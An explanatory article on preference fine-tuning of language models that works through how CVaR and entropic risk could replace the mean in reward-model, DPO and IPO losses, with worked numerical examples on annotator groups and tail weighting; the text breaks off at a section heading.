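# Convex risk measures in preference fine-tuning: what CVaR and entropic risk change

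## What does preference fine-tuning average over?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model towards responses that people prefer. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Many thousands of these choices feed a single training objective, which is usually an average. Convex risk measures, a family of rules from mathematical finance that includes conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and entropic risk, are other ways to combine many losses into one number. What they would change depends on where the ordinary method takes an average and what it averages over.

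### Preference pairs and the reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT later reused. They hired about 40 contractors to judge outputs. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, and the researchers split the ranking into all its pairs, so nine responses yield 36 pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the other response $y_l$. Some teams also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, though Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that training tends to reduce the answer to a binary label. He also points out that both responses may be wrong, since the label records only which one the annotator thought better.

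Most methods connect these choices to a trainable quantity through the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change any of the probabilities.

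A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs this one score. Developers fit it by log loss. The penalty on a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made. If the model gave that choice a probability of 0.95, the penalty is 0.05. A coin flip costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.00. This penalty for ranking a pair differently from the recorded preference is the preference loss, and the reward model minimises its mean:

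$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}}_{\text{average over recorded pairs}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

In Lambert's sample code the whole expectation is a call to `mean()` at the end of one line.

Even this mean involves a choice of weights. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs together, because pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated. They kept the pairs from each ranking together and divided the ranking's loss by its number of pairs. Dividing also stops a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

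### The KL penalty and DPO

The reward model is a means to an end. In the next step the policy, which is the language model under training seen as a distribution over responses, writes answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

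$$\max_{\theta}\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}}_{\text{average over prompts and the policy's responses}}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which has strength $\beta$ and discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference policy, normally the same model before preference fine-tuning. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy's responses close to such text. It also discourages the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers. The KL term is itself a mean, the expected value of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses.

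Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing more than that difference. Substituting it into the log loss gives direct preference optimization, or DPO:

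$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}}_{\text{average over recorded pairs}}\left[-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The pairs, the log loss and the expectation are the same as before. The only change is that the score is now the policy's own shift in probability relative to the reference.

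DPO already concentrates on its mistakes to some extent. Its gradient weights each pair by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows as the policy's implied rewards order the pair more wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this factor. But the factor comes from the shape of the log loss and has a ceiling, so a badly wrong pair gets hardly more weight than a merely wrong one. The factor also doesn't depend on whether the bad pairs are scattered through the data or all come from one kind of prompt. Lambert lists equal treatment of every pair among DPO's weaknesses, one that several later variants try to fix.

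### What a mean cannot tell apart

Take two policies and ten equally common prompts, with invented losses.

| Policy | Loss on each of nine prompts | Loss on the tenth prompt | Mean loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uneven | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Training on the mean gives no reason to choose the even policy over the uneven one. If the uneven policy's loss on the nine easy prompts drops from 0.3 to 0.29 and its loss on the tenth stays at 2.3, it has the lower mean loss, at 0.491. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about win rates, the share of comparisons in which people prefer a policy's response to an alternative. A policy with an occasional catastrophic output can have the same average win rate as a policy with none, and a response that some people love and others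 hate can tie with one that nearly everyone finds acceptable.

Which failures are rare depends on the data. Of the InstructGPT prompts, 45.6% were for generating text and 1.9% were for extracting information, so the same improvement raises the mean 24 times as much on generation as on extraction. More than 96% of the data was English. Ouyang and colleagues allowed at most 200 prompts per user, which limits the weight of any one user but does not balance tasks or languages.

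Rare failures are hard to see in evaluation too. The InstructGPT labelers flagged outputs for problems such as harmful advice, violent content and denigration of a protected class. Ouyang and colleagues found that most of these flags were too rare on ordinary prompts to show a statistically significant difference between models. This result is weak evidence about the models, but it shows how little an average over ordinary prompts reveals about their rare failures.

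Preference fine-tuning also averages over annotators, although the formulas above have no term for them. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To limit cost, most comparisons had only one labeler, so the dataset seldom shows whether others would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning to the average labeler may be undesirable where people disagree. They gave the example of text that disproportionately affects a minority group, whose members' preferences one might want to weight more heavily.

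### Two groups and one probability

The simplest example of the difficulty has one prompt, two responses and two groups of annotators. Group A is 80% of the annotators, and its members prefer response 1 with probability 0.9. Group B is the other 20%, and its members prefer response 1 with probability 0.2. The data does not record each annotator's group, so the model must output a single probability $p$ that response 1 wins.

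Across the whole population, response 1 wins with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$. The average log loss is therefore $-0.76\log p - 0.24\log(1-p)$. Its derivative is zero where $0.76/p = 0.24/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.76$.

| | Share of annotators | Prefers response 1 | Loss if $p$ matched the group | Loss at $p = 0.76$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
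| Group B | 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Mean | | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Some loss is unavoidable because members of the same group sometimes disagree. Sharing a model raises the loss above this minimum by 0.06 for group A and 0.70 for group B. Group B's total loss is well above the 0.69 that 50/50 predictions would give.

The fitting has worked correctly. At $p = 0.76$, the gradient from an average member of B pushes $p$ down four times as hard as the gradient from an average member of A pushes it up (0.56 against 0.14, with respect to the score gap). A has four times as many members, so the two groups' total gradients cancel. More data from the same population would not move the balance point.

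The trained policy can favour one response much more strongly than $p$ does. A $p$ of 0.76 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.15, and the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference policy's odds by $\exp(1.15/\beta)$. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives response 1 in 76% of cases. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 100,000 to 1, so the policy almost never gives B's preferred answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small gap in learned reward can shift a great deal of probability when the KL penalty is weak. They also report that many developers take a majority vote among annotators before fitting the reward model. In the example, a large enough panel would then record response 1 every time, and the fitted $p$ would move towards 1.

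Halpern and colleagues show that with more than two responses, unlimited data and no constraints on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score. This measure from voting theory is the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Ranking by it favours broad acceptability over intense support, so it is not obviously bad for minorities. It sometimes picks a compromise that no group strongly objects to, though no such compromise is available in the two-response case.

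The average loss also does not measure average satisfaction. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of groups that each follow a different one, and that DPO does not in general maximise the average reward across groups. In the running example, A's reward gap is 2.20 and B's is −1.39. Their weighted mean is 1.48, which would put $p$ at 0.81 rather than 0.76. The paper also gives a case in which DPO's ranking differs from the ranking by average reward. One type of reader strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium ones. Average reward is highest for the long and short summaries, but DPO favours the medium ones.

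Shirali and colleagues regard the average reward as the natural target, and their argument for it is the strongest objection in this literature to worst-case rules. Comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards therefore changes no recorded preference, but it can change the result of a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off group". They prove that, under weak technical conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) avoids this problem. The objection is weaker against rules that use preference losses, because the constant cancels in the reward gap. The figures 0.39 and 1.20 can therefore be compared directly, though equal log losses may not mean equal harm.

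Horwitz and colleagues propose replacing the expectation $\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]$ with $\mathcal{R}[\text{loss}]$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is a convex risk measure. The preference pairs and the KL penalty can stay the same. They write out their method mainly for one loss, but the same substitution works in DPO and most related methods. For the two groups, this means combining their losses by some rule other than the 80/20 mean. The new rule may lead to a different $p$, and if it does, the average loss will rise above 0.55.

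## How do CVaR and entropic risk weigh losses?

Any rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number could replace the mean, but many would favour the wrong changes to a policy. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have. *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) widens the class from coherent measures to convex ones. CVaR belongs to both classes and entropic risk only to the wider one. This difference affects how easily a setting carries over from one training loss to another.

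Let $L$ be a random loss, where larger is worse. Most of the calculations below use ten equally common prompts with these invented losses:

$$0.1,\quad 0.1,\quad 0.2,\quad 0.2,\quad 0.3,\quad 0.3,\quad 0.4,\quad 0.6,\quad 1.2,\quad 2.6.$$

Their mean is 0.60, and seven of the ten prompts do better than that.

### The three axioms

Li (2016), in *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*, states the axioms for losses. Let $M$ be another loss on the same prompts, $c$ a constant and $t$ a share between 0 and 1. A convex risk measure $\mathcal{R}$ satisfies

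$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{monotonicity:} && \text{if } L \ge M \text{ on every prompt, then } \mathcal{R}(L) \ge \mathcal{R}(M),\\
&\text{translation invariance:} && \mathcal{R}(L + c) = \mathcal{R}(L) + c,\\
&\text{convexity:} && \mathcal{R}\big(tL + (1-t)M\big) \le t\,\mathcal{R}(L) + (1-t)\,\mathcal{R}(M).
\end{aligned}$$

Monotonicity rules out risk measures that can rise when losses fall, such as the mean loss plus three times the variance. A policy with a loss of 1 on every prompt scores 1. If its loss falls to 0 on half the prompts, the mean drops to 0.5 but the variance rises to 0.25, so the score rises to 1.25. Another fault of the variance is that it treats unusually good and unusually bad outcomes alike, as Hamel (2018) points out in *Monetary Measures of Risk*.

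Translation invariance means that if every loss rises by 1, the risk also rises by 1, which keeps the risk in the units of the loss. This excludes the variance, which would not change, and the plain average of $\exp(L)$, which would grow by a factor of 2.7. The axiom comes from finance, where the risk of a position is the amount of cash that would make it acceptable. Li considers it more dependent on the field of application than monotonicity is. In preference fine-tuning, the argument for it is mostly practical, because adding a constant to the loss does not change the training gradient, just as under the mean.

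In finance, convexity expresses the idea that diversification should not increase risk. In training, it matters because it can keep an optimisation problem convex. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, prove that if a loss is convex in the quantities one controls, its CVaR is too, so every local minimum is a global one. The log loss is convex in the gap between two reward scores, so this result applies when one fits the scores directly, but not when one trains the weights of a neural network, because even the mean loss is not convex in those weights.

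### Why value-at-risk is not convex

Value-at-risk (VaR) with tail fraction $a$ is the loss threshold at which the worst fraction $a$ of cases begins. Formally, it is the smallest $\zeta$ for which $P(L > \zeta) \le a$. In the ten-prompt example with $a = 0.2$, VaR is 0.6 because exactly two prompts have larger losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that VaR is popular enough to appear in industry regulations.

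VaR is not convex, as an example with two policies, ten prompts and $a = 0.15$ shows. The first policy has a loss of 2 on prompt 1, the second has a loss of 2 on prompt 2, and neither has any other losses. Each policy has a VaR of 0, because only 10% of its cases have a positive loss. Averaging their losses prompt by prompt gives a loss of 1 on both prompts 1 and 2, so 20% of cases have a positive loss and VaR is 1. The blend therefore has a higher VaR than either policy, although its worst loss is only half as large. This happens because each policy's failure is rare enough to lie entirely beyond the threshold, where it does not affect VaR.

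For the same reason, VaR does not measure how large the losses in the tail are. If the largest of the ten losses were 26 instead of 2.6, VaR at $a = 0.2$ would still be 0.6. VaR is also unstable, since reducing $a$ from 0.20 to 0.19 makes it jump from 0.6 to 1.2. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) point out in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that choosing a policy by its VaR under an uncertain reward is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

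### CVaR as an average and as a minimum

Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst fraction $a$ of cases. One can write it as the average of VaR over all the smaller tail fractions:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(L) = \frac{1}{a}\int_0^a \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

At $a = 0.2$, CVaR is the mean loss on the worst two of the ten prompts, $(1.2 + 2.6)/2 = 1.90$. For the two policies on which VaR failed, CVaR at $a = 0.15$ is 1.33 each and 1.00 for their blend. The blend's CVaR does not exceed 1.33, as convexity requires.

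A common shorthand describes CVaR as the mean of the losses beyond VaR. This is right for continuous distributions but can be wrong for a finite list. With $a = 0.25$, the worst quarter of ten prompts is two and a half prompts, so half of the prompt with loss 0.6 belongs in the tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25} = \frac{2.6 + 1.2 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6}{2.5} = 1.64.$$

The mean of the losses strictly above VaR would be 1.90, and the mean of those at or above it would be 1.47. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that neither average is coherent, and that CVaR is well behaved because it splits the boundary case. Splitting also makes CVaR continuous in $a$. Lowering $a$ from 0.20 to 0.19 raises CVaR only from 1.90 to 1.94, whereas VaR doubles.

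Their best-known result removes the need to find the tail first:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(L) = \min_{\zeta}\Big\{\zeta + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\zeta)_+\big]\Big\}, \qquad (z)_+ = \max(z, 0).$$

Raising $\zeta$ a little increases the first term at rate 1 and reduces the second at rate $P(L > \zeta)/a$. The two rates balance when exactly a fraction $a$ of losses exceed $\zeta$, so the best $\zeta$ is the VaR. Substituting the VaR for $\zeta$ gives the VaR plus the average amount by which tail losses exceed it, which is the tail mean. In the example with $a = 0.2$, the expression in braces is 2.00 at $\zeta = 0.4$, 1.90 at both 0.6 and 1.2, and 2.30 at 2.0. It is flat between 0.6 and 1.2 because any threshold in that range leaves the same two prompts above it.

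Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising the expression over the policy and $\zeta$ together gives the same best policy as minimising CVaR directly. The threshold $\zeta$ becomes one more trainable number, so training doesn't require sorting the whole dataset at every step.

At $a = 1$, the tail includes all the data, so CVaR is the mean loss. When $a$ is no larger than the probability of the worst case, CVaR is the maximum loss. With ten equally common prompts, CVaR reaches its maximum of 2.6 at $a = 0.1$ and stays there for smaller $a$.

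### Entropic risk

Entropic risk averages the exponentials of the losses and then takes a logarithm to return to the original units:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\lambda(L) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda L}\big], \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a loss of 0.1 enters the average as $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$, and a loss of 2.6 enters as $e^{2.6} \approx 13.46$. The ten exponentials average 2.745, and the entropic risk is the logarithm of that average, about 1.01.

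For small $\lambda$ one can expand the exponential and then the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\lambda(L) = \mathbb{E}[L] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(L) + \frac{\lambda^2}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L - \mathbb{E}[L])^3\big] + \cdots$$

As $\lambda$ approaches 0, entropic risk approaches the mean, and the first correction is $\lambda/2$ times the variance. The ten losses have a variance of 0.54, so the first two terms give $0.60 + 0.27\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this is 0.627, close to the exact value of 0.628. At $\lambda = 1$ it is 0.87, well below the exact value of 1.01. Most of that difference comes from the third term, which is large because the losses have one long upper tail. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, consider entropic risk's use of higher moments an advantage over criteria that combine only a mean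 and a variance.

The higher terms also make entropic risk monotone. The mean plus three times the variance, used in the earlier example, is the two-term approximation at $\lambda = 6$. It gave the improved policy a risk of 1.25, worse than the original policy's 1, whereas the full formula gives the improved policy 0.88.

As $\lambda$ grows, entropic risk slowly approaches the largest loss. With $n$ equally common cases, it lies between $\max L - (\log n)/\lambda$ and $\max L$. At $\lambda = 5$, the lower bound and the exact value for the ten losses are both 2.14 to two decimal places.

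### Coherent and convex measures

A convex risk measure is coherent if it is also positively homogeneous, meaning that $\mathcal{R}(kL) = k\,\mathcal{R}(L)$ for every $k \ge 0$. CVaR has this property, so doubling the ten losses doubles the CVaR from 1.90 to 3.80. Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous, and at $\lambda = 1$ the same doubling triples its value from 1.01 to 3.03.

Sadana and colleagues present this as extra freedom, since risk can grow faster than the size of a position. For preference fine-tuning, it matters more that $\lambda$ has units. If someone doubles every loss, they must halve $\lambda$ to keep the relative weights the same. A value tuned on DPO's log loss therefore has a different effect under IPO, which also trains a policy directly on preferences but uses a squared error. The tail fraction $a$ has no units, so a setting of 10% selects the worst 10% of pairs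 under any loss, although a different loss may select different pairs.

### Risk as a worst-case reweighting

Every convex risk measure has a second description, in which an imaginary adversary changes how often each case occurs. Suppose that the data gives case $i$ probability $p_i$, and the adversary replaces it with $q_i$. Subject to a technical condition on continuity, Hamel gives the general form as

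$$\mathcal{R}(L) = \sup_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[L] - \gamma(q)\Big\},$$

where $\gamma(q)$ is a charge for choosing $q$. If the measure is coherent, there is no charge inside a permitted set and the adversary may not leave that set. A measure that is only convex can have a sliding charge. This is the dual form, and it shows where each measure puts its weight.

In CVaR the permitted set contains every reweighting with $q_i \le p_i/a$, so no case may count for more than $1/a$ times its original share:

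$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(L) = \max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[L] \;:\; q_i \le p_i/a\Big\}.$$

The proof takes two steps. For any permitted $q$ and any threshold $\zeta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L] = \zeta + \mathbb{E}_q[L - \zeta] \le \zeta + \mathbb{E}_q\big[(L-\zeta)_+\big] \le \zeta + \frac{1}{a}\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\zeta)_+\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, so the expected loss under any permitted reweighting is at most the minimum of that expression. The adversary reaches this minimum by multiplying the probabilities of the largest losses by the full $1/a$ until the total probability is 1, and giving losses below the threshold zero weight.

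For entropic risk, the charge is a KL divergence with strength $1/\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\lambda(L) = \max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[L] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

The best response for the adversary is $q_i^* = p_i\,e^{\lambda L_i}/\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda L}]$. To check this, note that $\log(q_i^*/p_i) = \lambda L_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Ent}_\lambda(L)$. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

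$$\mathbb{E}_q[L] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{Ent}_\lambda(L) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The last term is zero when $q = q^*$ and lowers the total otherwise.

The adversary's solution has the same form as the KL-penalised policy that DPO starts from, with the loss in place of the reward and $1/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A small $\lambda$ penalises reweighting heavily, which keeps the risk close to the mean loss.

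For the ten losses, the weights on each prompt are as follows.

| Loss on the prompt | Mean | CVaR, $a = 0.2$ | CVaR, $a = 0.5$ | Entropic, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (two prompts, each) | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 0.2 (two prompts, each) | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 (two prompts, each) | 10% | 0% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0% | 20% | 5.4% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0% | 20% | 6.6% |
| 1.2 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 12.1% |
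| 2.6 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 49.0% |
| Value of the measure | 0.60 | 1.90 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

The last two columns have almost the same value but very different weights. CVaR at $a = 0.5$ weights the four worst prompts equally and drops the four best. Entropic risk puts 49% of the weight on a single prompt and at least 4% on every other. Matching the two measures by value alone would therefore mean training on quite different mixtures of data. The entropic value is the average loss under its weights, 1.54, minus a KL penalty of 0.53, which gives 1.01. The CVaR value is the average loss under its own weights, with no penalty subtracted.

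CVaR weights losses only by their rank, while entropic risk weights them by their size. If the largest loss doubled to 5.2, CVaR at $a = 0.2$ would still give it 50% of the weight, but its entropic weight would rise from 49% to 93%. The entropic weight would be the same whether the loss came from a catastrophic answer or from a pair that an annotator labelled the wrong way round.

The parameter $\lambda$ also moves the weights faster than it moves the value.

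| $\lambda$ | Entropic risk | Weight on the largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 49% |
| 2 | 1.51 | 88% |
| 5 | 2.14 | 99.9% |

At $\lambda = 5$ the value is still well below the maximum of 2.6, but nine of the ten prompts have almost no influence.

### The link to distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains against the worst data distribution in a specified set around the observed one. The dual form shows that minimising CVaR is a case of DRO in which the cap $q_i \le p_i/a$ defines the set. CVaR therefore bounds the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction $a$ of the data, even if nobody has named that group. Putting all the weight on the group's members multiplies their shares by at most $1/a$, so the set includes that reweighting and the group's average loss cannot exceed $\mathrm{CVaR}_a$.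 In the ten-prompt example, no group of two or more prompts has an average loss above 1.90.

The same cap can apply to recorded groups. In the earlier example of two groups of annotators, minimizing the mean loss gave response 1 a probability of 0.76. If the dataset recorded each annotator's group, a developer could instead take CVaR with $a = 0.5$ over the two groups' average losses. Group B has the higher loss, so CVaR doubles that group's weight from 20% to 40%. The probability of response 1 that minimizes this reweighted loss is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. Giving group B more than 40% of the weight would require a smaller $a$.

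Entropic risk is a softer version, because the adversary pays for each departure from the data and has no fixed limit. The version with a limit, a KL budget of $\rho$, follows by choosing the best price:

$$\max_{q\,:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[L] = \inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\mathrm{Ent}_\lambda(L) + \frac{\rho}{\lambda}\Big\}.$$

For the ten losses, a budget of 0.53 corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ and gives the same average as above, 1.54. This correspondence shifts as training changes the losses, so holding either $\lambda$ or the budget constant makes the other vary.

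CVaR and entropic risk protect only against harms that already appear in the prompts, responses or comparisons, because they multiply the probabilities in the data and a missing failure has a probability of zero. Sadana and colleagues show a milder form of this limitation in entropic risk, which is too low on average when computed from a finite sample. Other forms of DRO can account for failures that the data does not contain. For example, *Distributions or Quantiles?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers Wasserstein neighbourhoods as well as KL neighbourhoods. Wasserstein neighbourhoods limit how far the loss values may move, so they allow losses worse than any observed.

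Critics often object that DRO can be too cautious. Lin and Zhou (2023), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, warn that it may perform poorly in situations much more likely than the worst case. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. To avoid this, they optimise a mixture of the expected result and CVaR. In the ten-prompt example, an equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at $a = 0.2$ has a value of 1.25. It puts 30% of the weight on each of the two worst prompts and 5% on each of the others, so the easy prompts still count. The mixture is still a coherent risk measure.

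### Signs and symbols

Published formulas for CVaR can look contradictory because authors differ on the sign of the variable and on the meaning of $\alpha$.

| Source | Variable | Meaning of $\alpha$ | Translation to loss $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | Loss | Confidence level, such as 0.95 | $a = 1 - \alpha$ |
| Hamel | Gain $X$ | Tail fraction | $L = -X$, $a = \alpha$ |
| Brown and colleagues | Return $X$, with CVaR maximised | Confidence level, usually 0.9 to 1 | $L = -X$, $a = 1 - \alpha$, and reverse the sign of the result |
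| Sadana and colleagues | Loss | Parameter of entropic risk | $\lambda = \alpha$ |

Hamel also writes $\beta$ for the parameter of entropic risk, the letter that preference fine-tuning uses for the strength of the KL penalty.

The definition of a convex risk measure in the preference-games paper by Horwitz and colleagues combines two incompatible sign conventions. Its monotonicity axiom, that $X \le Y$ implies $\mathcal{R}(X) \ge \mathcal{R}(Y)$, is for gains, while its translation axiom, $\mathcal{R}(X + c) = \mathcal{R}(X) + c$, is for losses. For $X = 0$ and $Y = 1$, the first axiom requires $\mathcal{R}(0) \ge \mathcal{R}(1)$, but the second requires $\mathcal{R}(1) = \mathcal{R}(0) + 1$, so no function can satisfy both. Reversing the inequality between the risks gives the axioms for losses, and changing the translation rule to $\mathcal{R}(X + c) = \mathcal{R}(X) - c$ gives those for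 gains.

Horwitz and colleagues' CVaR example fits neither correction. They give a CVaR of 0 for a payoff that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a CVaR of −1 for its negative. These are the means of the lowest payoffs, at least for tail fractions up to one half. This lower-tail mean obeys their translation rule, but it increases with the payoff and is concave, not convex. They probably had in mind a quantity to maximise, as Brown and colleagues do, and paired it with a definition meant for quantities to minimise. The mistake doesn't affect the lemma behind their argument for training a policy against itself, because the lemma assumes only the translation rule.

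This kind of mistake could make an implementation select the wrong tail. If the ten numbers were rewards, averaging the top 20% would give 1.90, the mean of the two best outcomes, and maximising that would be risk-seeking. A risk-averse objective would use the mean of the two worst, 0.10.

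## Over which source of variation is the risk taken?

A developer who minimises the CVaR of the worst 10% also has to specify what the 10% is taken from. The loss in preference fine-tuning varies across prompts, pairs of responses to the same prompt, annotators, and the alternatives that a response has to beat. Horwitz and colleagues give each of these four sources its own risk measure within a single loss, IPO. The choice of source can matter more than the choice between CVaR and entropic risk.

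### The IPO loss

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, does without the Bradley–Terry model. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, describe its aim as a policy whose responses beat those from a fixed distribution $\mu$ as often as possible, less the usual KL penalty. Write $p(y \succ \mu)$ for the average probability that people prefer $y$ to an opponent response $y''$ drawn from $\mu$. The best policy is then

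$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(p(y \succ \mu)/\beta\big),$$

which is the solution that DPO starts from, with a win rate in place of the reward. As in DPO, the normalising constant cancels when one compares two responses. Let $h_\theta(y,y')$ be the amount by which training has shifted their log odds:

$$h_\theta(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}{\pi_\theta(y')\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

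At the best policy, $h$ equals the difference in win rates divided by $\beta$. If $y$ wins 70% of its comparisons, $y'$ wins 50% and $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 2, so training should multiply the odds of $y$ against $y'$ by 7.4. The IPO loss is the squared distance from this target,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\rho}\Big[\big(h_\theta(y,y') - \tfrac1\beta\,[\,p(y\succ\mu) - p(y'\succ\mu)\,]\big)^2\Big],$$

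where $\rho$ supplies the pairs whose odds the loss checks and $\mu$ supplies the opponents.

### Four places for a risk measure

Two of the four means are visible in this formula, over prompts and over pairs. The win rate contains the other two, over opponents and over the people who judge. Replacing all four gives

$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathcal X}_{x}\,\mathcal{R}^{\rho}_{(y,y')}\Big[\big(h_\theta(y,y'\mid x) - \tfrac1\beta\,[\,S_x(y) - S_x(y')\,]\big)^2\Big],$$

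$$S_x(y) = 1 - \mathcal{R}^{\mathcal W}_{w}\,\mathcal{R}^{\mu}_{y''}\big[\,1 - P(y \succ y'' \mid x, w)\,\big],$$

where $w$ is the annotator or group. Horwitz and colleagues apply the inner measures directly to the probability of winning. The version here applies them to the probability of losing, so that a larger number is worse in all four places. If every $\mathcal{R}$ is a mean, the ordinary IPO loss returns.

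| Risk over | What a bad case is |
|---|---|
| Prompts | A prompt on which the policy's odds are far from their targets |
| Response pairs | Two responses to the same prompt whose relative odds are far from the target |
| Annotators or other groups | People who seldom prefer the response |
| Opponent responses | An alternative that usually beats the response |

The outer two measures depend on how poorly the policy fits its target, so a prompt to which every available answer is harmful has zero loss if the policy matches its target there. The inner two depend on how people judge the response, and they change the target itself.

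Suppose response A beats every opponent with probability 0.6. Response B beats 80% of opponents with probability 0.75 and the other 20% with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.62. B therefore scores slightly higher under the ordinary target, which is the mean. Under CVaR over opponents with $a = 0.2$, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, using the mean multiplies B's odds against A by 1.2, while using CVaR multiplies A's odds against B by 148.

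### Which risks change the solution

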